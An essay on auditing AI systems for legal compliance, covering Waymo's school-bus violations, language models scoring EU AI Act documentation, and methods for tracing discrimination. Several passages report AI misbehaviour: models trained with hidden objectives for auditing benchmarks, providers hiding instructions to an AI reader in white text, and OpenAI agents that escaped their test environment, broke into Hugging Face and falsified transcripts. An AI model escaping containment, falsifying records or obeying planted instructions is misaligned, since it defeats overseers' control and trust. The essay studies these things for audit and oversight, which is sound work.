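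Waymo gave its own explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove past it. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first related ticket. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 related tickets and no collisions.

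The district's count was higher. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week since August. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not have received them yet. In one video, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

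The August release can't easily explain all the violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine in a period that began in May 2025, three months before the release. Violations in Austin also continued after every car had the new software, with three in December and another on 12 January, and the total reached 24.

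The cars probably did improve, though the timing doesn't fit the November update particularly well. Between the letter and mid-January, Austin recorded five more violations in roughly five weeks of school, allowing for holidays. The old rate would have given seven or eight, but even with no improvement, chance would produce five or fewer about one time in four. By 9 March the total was only 25, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), which also reported that Waymo had paid every ticket on time. That was one more violation in about eight weeks, when the old rate would have given about 12, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance.

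On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no tickets since March. That is encouraging, but only places that look for violations issue tickets, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

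CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets to all vehicles by January, but testing Waymo's claim also requires knowing how many times its cars and human drivers met a stopped bus. The district's police say 98% of those ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. Comparing that figure with Waymo's record isn't fair either, because one company owns the whole fleet. Still, the fleet needs watching as a single driver, since one bad software release can put the same mistake in thousands of cars.

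### Would a monitor in the car have helped?

The monitor that the Etzionis proposed for self-driving cars could also apply a rule about school buses, written in the temporal logic used for safe distances:

G ( (stopped for bus ∧ signals active) → ¬move off )

A separate program could enforce the rule that a car stopped for a bus must not move off while the bus's signals are active. This would probably have prevented many of the violations in autumn 2025. The cars had recognised the bus and begun to yield, but the driving software then mistakenly gave priority to clearing the way. A simple check could have overruled it, like the circuit breaker in the Etzionis' comparison. The rule still needs exceptions, because Texas law lets a driver proceed when the bus driver gestures to do so. The monitor would therefore have to recognise gestures such as a wave of the hand.

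But Waymo's November update did much the same thing inside the driving software, which no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped. Violations continued, so at least some had other causes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

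A monitor that relied on the car's own reading of the scene would have had the same uncertainty, and one that accepted the assistant's answer would have let the car go. To prevent this violation, the monitor would have needed either better information than the car had, perhaps a radio signal from the bus, or an instruction to keep the car stopped whenever the signals were in doubt, even against a human's advice. That instruction is easy to program but would sometimes leave a car blocking the road beside a parked bus with its lights off. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how many of those delays are acceptable to prevent one violation.

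Someone also has to decide who receives an in-car monitor's alerts. Waymo's field monitoring worked quite well, since it caught the first case before the police did. But the alert went to Waymo, and eight weeks passed before every car had the fix. The school district and NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. If the monitor had also reported to the city, the district could have checked its bus footage in September and asked Waymo to stay away during bus hours two months earlier than it did.

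## Language models that read compliance documents

A runtime monitor needs a stream of decisions, and many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, don't produce one. Most of the evidence that a provider has met these duties is prose in the technical documentation it must write before putting the system on the market. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter et al., 2026) cites estimates that assessing one system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500.

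A language model can do the first reading of a system's compliance documents. The auditor gives it a short description of the system, the text of one article of the law, and the part of the documentation that deals with that article. The model compares the article's requirements with what the provider reports having done, rates the probability that the system complies from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explains its score in writing.

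Article 10, for example, requires training data that represent the people on whom the system will be used. If the provider reports in the documentation that 95% of the loan program's training records came from group A, the model should give a low score and name the provision. The model has no access to the records, so it cannot check whether the provider described them accurately.

### The Inspector and the Mechanic

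The Inspector in Marino and Lane's blueprint could be a language model that reads compliance documents, although they also allow for fixed rules or a set of tests. It would run on a schedule and pass each violation to the Mechanic, which might filter a dataset, retrain a model or amend a document. If repeated repairs failed the Inspector's checks, the software controlling both programs could pause the AI system. A regulator could run the Inspector while the developer ran the Mechanic, so outsiders would not need access to everything.

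Marino and Lane want the Inspector's information to be comprehensive, because the Inspector will pass an unlawful system if that information omits the fault. For the loan program, this means information about its training data, its accuracy, the loan officers' controls and its intended use. The intended use determines whether the high-risk rules apply. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, found that people had difficulty deciding whether a system is high-risk, especially non-experts.

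A model that receives every document at once may invent findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find absurd statements planted in more documents than it could process, and it made up plausible ones. An auditor can reduce this risk by sending documents in small batches and using ordinary software to check that every passage the model quotes is in the file.

The information also has to be current. Marino and Lane write that data even a fraction of a second old increase the risk of error. That standard is reasonable for a cyberattack but far too strict for a loan program that changes every few months. A more ordinary danger is that the official record is out of date.

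Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this danger with 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Language models checked answers that cited the old standards, and could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents. For 24 of the standards, the researchers also showed the models an amendment record from which they had deleted the replacement, so that it listed the old standard as still in force. Without this record, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations, but with it GPT-5.5 caught only 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the three models that the record was incomplete recovered most of the missed citations, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. A bank's out-of-date register of model versions could mislead an Inspector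 in the same way.

Finally, the information has to be attestable, meaning verifiable even when it comes from a company the auditor has no reason to trust. For example, the loan program's provider may have bought its training data from another firm. Marino and Lane call remote verification an open problem, and cryptographic attestation is one of the methods under study.

The blueprint is weak here because the Mechanic may edit documents. If the Inspector reads only documents, the loop can end with a better description of an unchanged system. Marino and Lane hope that later Inspectors will also test the models and datasets, which would make it harder to pass through edits to the documents alone.

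### A benchmark made of invented documents

Marino and Lane also helped to build *AIReg-Bench*, which measures how well language models do the reading. Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write some:

1. It invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch.
2. For each combination of a system and an article, it wrote profiles of whether and how the system broke the article. The five articles cover risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).
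3. It wrote an excerpt of documentation to fit each profile, without stating whether the system complied.

This produced 120 excerpts, a third of which the researchers steered towards compliance and the rest towards a violation. Six legal experts (two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student) scored the excerpts, with three of them reading each one for about 20 minutes. The median of the three scores became the standard, regardless of the violation the researchers had intended. The experts also judged most of the excerpts plausible as real documentation.

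One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards. Outlying districts had about 35% of the area's roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports in the training data, and the system's risk scores there were 17% lower on average. The provider partly corrected this and added a warning to the operating instructions. The experts gave the system 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3, with the explanation that the provider had documented the bias thoroughly but not resolved it.

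### What the scores mean

The researchers gave the same task to ten models and compared their scores with the experts' median:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Mean error (points) | Above the experts | Below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
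| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

The mean error is the average distance between the model's score and the median expert's. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the excerpts, from least to most compliant, matches the experts', with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. A model that consistently scored one point too high could have a perfect rank correlation and still pass systems that the experts would fail.

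Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

This version of kappa squares each disagreement, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median exactly on 72 excerpts, missed by one point on 41 and missed by two points on the other 7. Its average squared disagreement was (41 × 1 + 7 × 4) ÷ 120 = 0.575. Randomly shuffling its scores among the excerpts would give an average of about 4.2, so kappa is 1 − 0.575 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.863.

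The scores were within one point on all but 7 excerpts. Even a single point can change the verdict, because the researchers counted 4 and 5 as compliant and 1 to 3 as non-compliant when they needed a yes or no.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and almost none lower, so a regulator relying on it would pass many systems that lawyers would question. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors, it was mostly too strict, which takes up a provider's time but is less likely to let a violation through.

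Telling a lenient model to be harsher can lower its scores without making it better at identifying which excerpts deserve low ones. With such an instruction, GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.13 points above the experts' instead of 0.46, but its mean error rose from 0.56 to 0.64 and its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722. Removing the text of the legal article reduced kappa even more, to 0.654, so an auditor should always supply the law rather than rely on the model's memory of it.

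### When the experts disagree

The experts often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha works much like kappa but can compare more than two people, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. One unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient expert account for much of the disagreement. Without them alpha rises to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept both experts' scores to avoid excluding anyone after seeing the results.

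The best model's 0.863 does not show that it agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other, because the model was compared with the experts' median, which discards the most extreme opinions, while alpha compares individual experts. A fairer test is whether the model's scores are closer to the other experts' scores than the replaced expert's scores are. On 60 excerpts scored by three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any one of the three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace either of two, and the other seven models could not replace any.

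The median can also hide a serious dispute. In the case with the widest disagreement, a credit-scoring system under Article 9, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark treated 5 as correct, so a model that answered 1 was four points off even though one expert had reached the same conclusion. If these documents described the bank's loan program, its supervisor would want to know that one expert had scored them 1. An oversight program should therefore report the range of plausible readings and send disputed cases to a lawyer. Running several models may reveal some disputes, though the models can share the same errors.

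In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's high-risk requirements into three categories. They agreed most on duties to produce documents, and least where they had to recognise a risk specific to AI. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on another chance-corrected scale. According to the study, agreement among people with the same professional background shows that they are consistent, but not that they read the law correctly.

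Marino and Lane concede that if compliance really has grey areas, they threaten the whole idea of computing it. The benchmark's experts have already found some, and courts have not had a chance to settle what the high-risk duties require because those duties don't apply yet.

### What newer models can do

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores on the benchmark for their successors. The closest recent evidence is about knowledge of the Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a contest run by the German consultancy regenold, with 110 open questions and up to five criteria for a correct answer to each. Another language model judged the answers against these criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgments checked.

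GPT-5.5 with web search met every criterion on 89.1% of the questions. When a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, its score on the second attempt was 84.8%. Two of the five specialised assistants did better than GPT-5.5 on an overall measure that also rewards brevity and speed, but the best of them met every criterion on 90.3% of the questions, only 1.2 percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

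One benchmark question was about a company that wanted to use a high-risk system for a new purpose that was not high-risk. According to the benchmark, the company need not keep logs for that use, but 39 of the 48 judgments found that the answers had missed this. An Inspector that made this mistake in an audit would raise a false alarm. The questions use the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the July amendment moved the deadlines, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows the current deadlines.

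A model can have thorough knowledge of the Act and still accept what a provider writes too readily. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have this weakness too, since they followed a faulty record even when they were given the evidence against it.

### Documents written to please the reader

The benchmark leaves out the case that should worry an auditor most, because the instructions to GPT-4.1-mini ruled out violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the paperwork. The provider of the traffic system, for instance, disclosed its own failings with exact percentages. Agreement with the experts therefore shows that a model can recognise a violation the provider has described, but neither the models nor the experts could have found one the provider had left out.

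Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good assessment. The loan program's provider could do this without lying, by running the same language model on its drafts and submitting whichever scored best. Suppose that one rewording in five raises the score from 3 to 4. If the provider tries ten independent rewordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though the loan program hasn't changed. More crudely, the provider could hide an instruction to the model in the file, perhaps as white text on a white page. An auditor can catch that by comparing the text the model receives with what a person sees.

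Providers can also simply state the conclusion they want. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain in which an AI agent handled each step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, and another language model, acting as auditor, had to find it. In one version of the experiment, when no agent had suggested the right step, the auditor found it from the reports in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The auditor found the right step in 60.3% of the same cases when it used the original documentation.

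Much of the trouble came from a single clause in which the agents named the step they suspected. Deleting it raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% when the agents were wrong, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when they were right. The clause also misled more capable auditors. On a smaller set of cases in which the agents were wrong, deleting it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

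Supply chains differ from compliance files, but the comparison raises a concern about *AIReg-Bench*. Its excerpts contain no claims of compliance, and the models were instructed to ignore any they found. Real providers write documentation to demonstrate compliance, so it will often contain such claims. An auditor could score each document twice, once as submitted and once without the sentences that state a legal conclusion. A large difference would show that the model had been relying on the provider's opinion.

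In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools that claim to check compliance with the EU AI Act, including one from the European Commission. Eight were questionnaires that assessed the user's own answers and did not read any documents. The researchers found that the tools did not check what users entered and warned that relying on them could create a "false sense of compliance".

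### Checking the papers against the running system

Documentation can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive. Ikeda and Ishikawa (*Where the Evidence Lives*, 2026) built a chatbot companion called Lita, which nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita was supposed to merge each new observation about a user with similar earlier ones and increase its confidence in it. The colleagues rated its recall of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale.

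Months later, the system's logs and source code showed that two of its three layers of memory had never merged anything. The code compared entries by splitting them at the spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The layer meant to model users had discarded 73.6% of its observations, and someone who read only the design would not have noticed either problem.

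Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend setting each claim about a system against the records that could confirm it, and marking it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. An oversight program could do this for the bank. The language model would pick out the claims in the documentation, and ordinary software would compare them with the records wherever it could:

| Claim in the documentation | Record to check | Result |
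|---|---|---|
| The gap in approval rates is 3 points | The bank's decision log | Contradicted: the gap is 15 points |
| The bank runs the version that the provider tested | Fingerprints of the model file in the test report and the log | Supported: they match |
| A loan officer reviews every refusal | The officers' confirmations | Unresolved: each refusal has one, but a click is not a review |
| The provider trained the model without zip codes | The provider's training data | Unresolved: the bank doesn't hold the data |

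A fingerprint here is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the log doesn't include one, the auditor could have a thorough test report about a model that the bank no longer uses.

The contradiction in the first row doesn't prove that the provider lied, because it may have measured a 3-point gap among its own test applicants, whose incomes and debts differed from those of the bank's applicants. To check, the auditor needs to know which model and data produced the figure. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models under the Act, points out that documentation need not record the exact test run behind a value. A provider could easily fix this by storing the date of the test and the fingerprints of the model and the test data with every figure, so that the auditor could repeat the test.

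The auditor can use any rights of access to check the unresolved claims. Once the high-risk duties apply, the bank's supervisor could search the training data for zip codes. To find out what the loan officers actually do, someone would have to watch them work.

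## Finding out why a system broke the law

Logs, test cases and documents can establish that the bank's program approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, but a court may also have to decide how the gap arose. Etzioni and Etzioni expect their interrogator program to determine whether abuse was deliberate or accidental. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, they also describe using it to investigate a series of drone crashes, which might be caused by sabotage by workers who oppose drones, a design flaw, or a flaw in the AI software that flies them.

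An investigator can look for a software flaw in the drone itself, but the workers' opposition to drones lies outside it. An interrogator might find a damaged part and still not know whether anyone damaged it on purpose.

The Etzionis' example of the cancer patient's loan has a similar difficulty. They treat the use of stolen hospital records as deliberate and an inference from the patient's shopping as accidental. But a programmer could deliberately build a program that looks for wig purchases, and a bank could buy a dataset without knowing that it contained stolen records. Software can often determine where the information came from, but that doesn't establish what people meant to do.

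### Why the law asks about intent

The Etzionis point out that the law generally punishes deliberate offences much more harshly than unintended ones, as with first-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. American discrimination law also distinguishes intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) from unintended discrimination (disparate impact), and business necessity can excuse only the latter. Since 1991, federal job-discrimination law has also allowed victims to claim compensatory and punitive damages for disparate treatment, but not for disparate impact.

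A bank may also have known about a gap and left it alone, which is different from ordering the gap or failing to notice it. The Supreme Court dealt with something similar in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An interrogator would therefore have to distinguish between two managers who knew about the gap and made the same decision for different reasons.

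### Two programs that give the same answers

American lenders generally can't ask about race, so a program designed to use race would have to estimate it from other data. Suppose one provider's programmers want to exclude group B. They pick five zip codes where most residents belong to that group and write a rule that takes 40 points off the score of anyone living there. Another provider trains a model on past lending decisions, and the model learns to take 40 points off in the same five zip codes. The two programs are otherwise the same.

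Both programs return the same answer to every application, so even a million queries would give an auditor two identical sets of results. Any method that works only from those results must reach the same verdict on both programs. If it calls the first program's violation deliberate, it wrongly accuses the second provider. A more intelligent interrogator would not do better, because the answers don't contain the information needed to tell the programs apart.

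Access to the model's weights would help in this case, since a handwritten rule looks different from a learned one. But a provider can also discriminate through its choice of training data. Two companies could train the same model on the same records with the same settings. One might choose those records because a manager saw that they would teach the model to avoid group B, while the other might simply have no other records. The two models would have identical weights, so inspecting them would not show which company meant to discriminate.

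### Methods for finding the cause

An interrogator can still learn a good deal about how a program reaches its decisions, which narrows down what people could have intended. The simplest method is to repeat the paired test for each input. The auditor replaces the debts on a refused application with those of an approved applicant, restores the original debts, then does the same with the income, the zip code and so on. If a change turns the refusal into an approval, that input mattered for that applicant.

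Changing one input at a time can miss causes that overlap. Suppose the program refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and also anyone from five zip codes. If an applicant fails both tests, changing only the debts or only the zip code won't reverse the refusal, so neither appears to matter. The auditor can instead change the inputs cumulatively, in every possible order, and average the effect of each, which is called its Shapley value. In this example, whichever input changes second produces the approval, so each is assigned half the effect. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to try, so auditors usually estimate the values from a sample. Some combinations will also describe people who don't exist, such as a tenant paying a village rent in Manhattan, and the program's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

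Once the auditor knows that zip code matters, they can test whether it is a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for race. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 past borrowers from each group, 600 from group B but only 100 from group A live in the five zip codes. A borrower from those areas then has an 86% chance (600 out of 700) of belonging to group B, compared with 50% for the sample as a whole, so zip code predicts group membership well.

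Zip code might also predict default for legitimate reasons. Suppose 7.4% of borrowers in the five zip codes default, and 5.2% elsewhere. The bank would say that the areas are riskier. The auditor can check by comparing default rates inside and outside the five areas for each group separately. If 4% of group A and 8% of group B default wherever they live, the whole difference between the areas comes from the mix of groups living there, and zip code predicts default only because it indicates the applicant's probable group. If borrowers from the five areas default more often within each group as well, the bank has a better argument. Either way, the figures cover only the people the bank lent to.

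Removing the zip code may not help, because a program can often reconstruct it from the applicant's branch, employer and telephone number. So an auditor should also train a separate model to predict group membership from all the inputs together.

A third method is to imitate the program with a simpler model that a person can read. The auditor records the program's decisions on, say, 10,000 applications and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them. If the tree agrees with the program 96% of the time, it still leaves 400 decisions unexplained, and those could include all the decisions in which a rule denied 300 people loans because of their zip codes. The auditor therefore has to measure agreement separately for group B's refusals. Even then, a tree can reach the same answers using different rules, and a company that chooses its own simpler model can choose one that makes its program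 look better than it is.

For comparison, the auditor could also train a simpler model on past repayments, using only income, existing debts and loan size. If it produced a gap of 6 points between the groups, the other 9 points would have to come from something else in the bank's program. That might be the zip code, or a lawful factor that the simple model lacks, such as the length of the applicant's credit history.

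### Was the model trained on stolen records?

To find out where the model got the cancer patient's information, the auditor can first look for the hospital's records in the training data. If the provider has deleted the data or won't hand it over, a *membership inference* test may help. Models often fit their training records slightly better than other records. For each stolen record, the auditor finds 99 similar ones the provider could not have had, and ranks all 100 by how well the model fits them.

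If the model never saw the stolen records, each has a 5% chance of ranking among the five best fits in its comparison set, so about five of 100 would rank there by chance. If 20 do, chance is a very poor explanation.

A negative result proves much less, because a credit model that learned a few hundred numbers from a million borrowers may retain almost no trace of any one of them. The test also needs comparison records that are similar to the stolen ones. Otherwise, the ranking may only show that hospital patients differ from other people. A hospital could prepare for thefts by adding a few invented patients to its files, since nobody could have obtained those records from any other source. A positive result shows that the records were in the training data, but not who put them there or whether that person knew they were stolen.

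### Reading a model's internal activity

The methods described so far work on any program. If the bank's decisions come from a language model, an auditor with full access can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn those numbers into English using two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a description of a list of numbers, and the second tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry the information in the numbers. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the context only implied. An auditor of a lending model would look for similar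 information.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the layer of the model that the auditor reads. It recommends checking repeated themes by independent means before treating them as audit findings. In the bank's case, the auditor could alter the part of the activations that seems to represent the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes.

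Other tools look for the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If a model inferred a neighbourhood's racial make-up from a zip code and issued a refusal on that basis, that inference would matter most to a court. The Jacobian lens, another tool from Anthropic, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards much of the noise and finds such steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

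These tools can work well if the auditor knows what fault to look for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained two language models to promote an invented dessert, to argue for Ptolemy's astronomy and to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then split the models' activations into features and ranked them. The feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. But the ranking compared conversations that showed the objective with conversations that didn't, so the researchers had already sorted their examples by the fault they were looking for. An auditor could use the same method to check for suspected racial bias, but not to find a fault they didn't already suspect.

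### Agents that look for planted faults

Researchers have tested whether AI agents can investigate without such a hint. They usually train a fault into a model and have an agent look for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) introduced a test of this kind, in which the fault is a hidden goal. Later that year, the company gave the test to an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for reading the model's internals. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify the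 correct answer.

*AuditBench* repeated the experiment with its 56 models. The researchers had planted each hidden behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They had then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, worked until it had written about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then named ten possible behaviours. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

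| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus the model's guesses at what a user would write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote many different prompts for the investigator. Without that help, these three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Some tools turned up good evidence that the agent failed to use, because it seldom called the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

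These rates are too low for a court to rely on, and the scoring was generous. An investigator could name the correct cause along with nine wrong ones. A regulator could still use such a list to decide what to examine next.

Later results are better, at least on the easier models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better honesty-steering tool. On the models trained with documents, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of attempts with this tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The investigator had already reached 83% to 87% on those models with the best tool in *AuditBench*, which needed no access to the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents using their text descriptions did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without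 its training data.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that retrains a small part of the suspect model. The method exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven *AuditBench* models tested. The researchers had started with 13 models but dropped six that did not show their supposed behaviour often enough, or clearly more often than the unmodified model. An investigator that finds nothing in a benchmark model may therefore sometimes be correct. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

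Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) came closer to discrimination law in *How to train your model organism*. They trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. An investigator agent's success at finding these biases depended partly on how well a model had kept its general abilities during training. Some models in an older set they re-examined had learned to answer only yes or no and gave no reasons when asked, which made them harder to audit. A loan program that only approves or refuses is more like those models than like a chatbot. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that what the auditing agent knows at the start can also matter.

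None of these experiments tests the Etzionis' claim. Researchers planted all the faults on purpose, so an agent that always answered "deliberate" would never be wrong. To test the claim, researchers would need pairs of models with the same fault, one whose builders ordered it and one that picked it up from ordinary data, and the agent would have to tell which was which. According to the argument about identical programs, the agent could only guess if the two models were identical.

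### How far Anthropic trusts its tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

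Lindsey thinks tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are the more tractable approach. Anthropic already uses them in monitors that run on its working systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. They are becoming more necessary because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An investigator who reads only the written reasoning therefore sees less of what happened.

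The team also uses these tools to investigate incidents. Lindsey says this work often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decisions. An auditor could ask the same questions about a model that refused a loan, but the answers would not reveal what anyone at the bank had in mind.

### Where the proof of intent is

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation depended heavily on records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that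 the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

A lender can avoid some of this trouble by keeping a working copy of every version of its program, with the data and settings that produced it, and by storing its logs where the program can't alter them. An investigator could then retrain the model on the original data. If it again learned to mark down the five zip codes without being told to, the markdown could have happened without anyone writing a rule against group B, though someone might still have chosen the data to disadvantage that group.

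To find out why a system broke the law, an investigator needs what people wrote at the time. A version history shows who added the zip code to the model, when, and what the model did before and after. Design notes may show that a manager rejected a version trained without zip codes, although it lost no more money and had a gap of only 5 points. An email might explain why. If the manager wrote that the smaller gap would bring in too many customers from group B, the plaintiffs have evidence of intent that no test of the program could supply. If the manager wrote that the other version took too long to process applications, the email is evidence of a business reason instead.

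Language models can help here by reading 200,000 emails and picking out the few dozen that discuss zip codes, a use the Etzionis did not describe. People can then question the senders under oath. The evidence may still be missing, because a manager who wants to discriminate can give the instruction aloud, and an honest engineer may never have written down a reason for an ordinary choice. In the Etzionis' lawsuit, the bank's written instruction not to use race or zip code counts in its favour, unless other documents show that it told the programmers something else.

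## Keeping an audit valid when the system changes

An auditor tests one version of a program during one period, so a March report on the bank's program doesn't cover a version released in April. A clean test of Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have given little assurance about the software released that August.

### How an audit goes out of date

The provider may replace the model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for one of Mistral's language models with a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the change from outside and found the explanation in the company's public changelog. A system can also change by accident. The same paper notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected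 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A model may also keep learning after its release. Suppose the bank's program adjusts itself after every repayment or default, and the parity gap widens by 0.1 percentage points a week. An auditor who compares each week with the one before will probably miss the change, but after a year the gap will have grown from 15 points to about 20. The auditor therefore has to keep comparing the program with the audited version.

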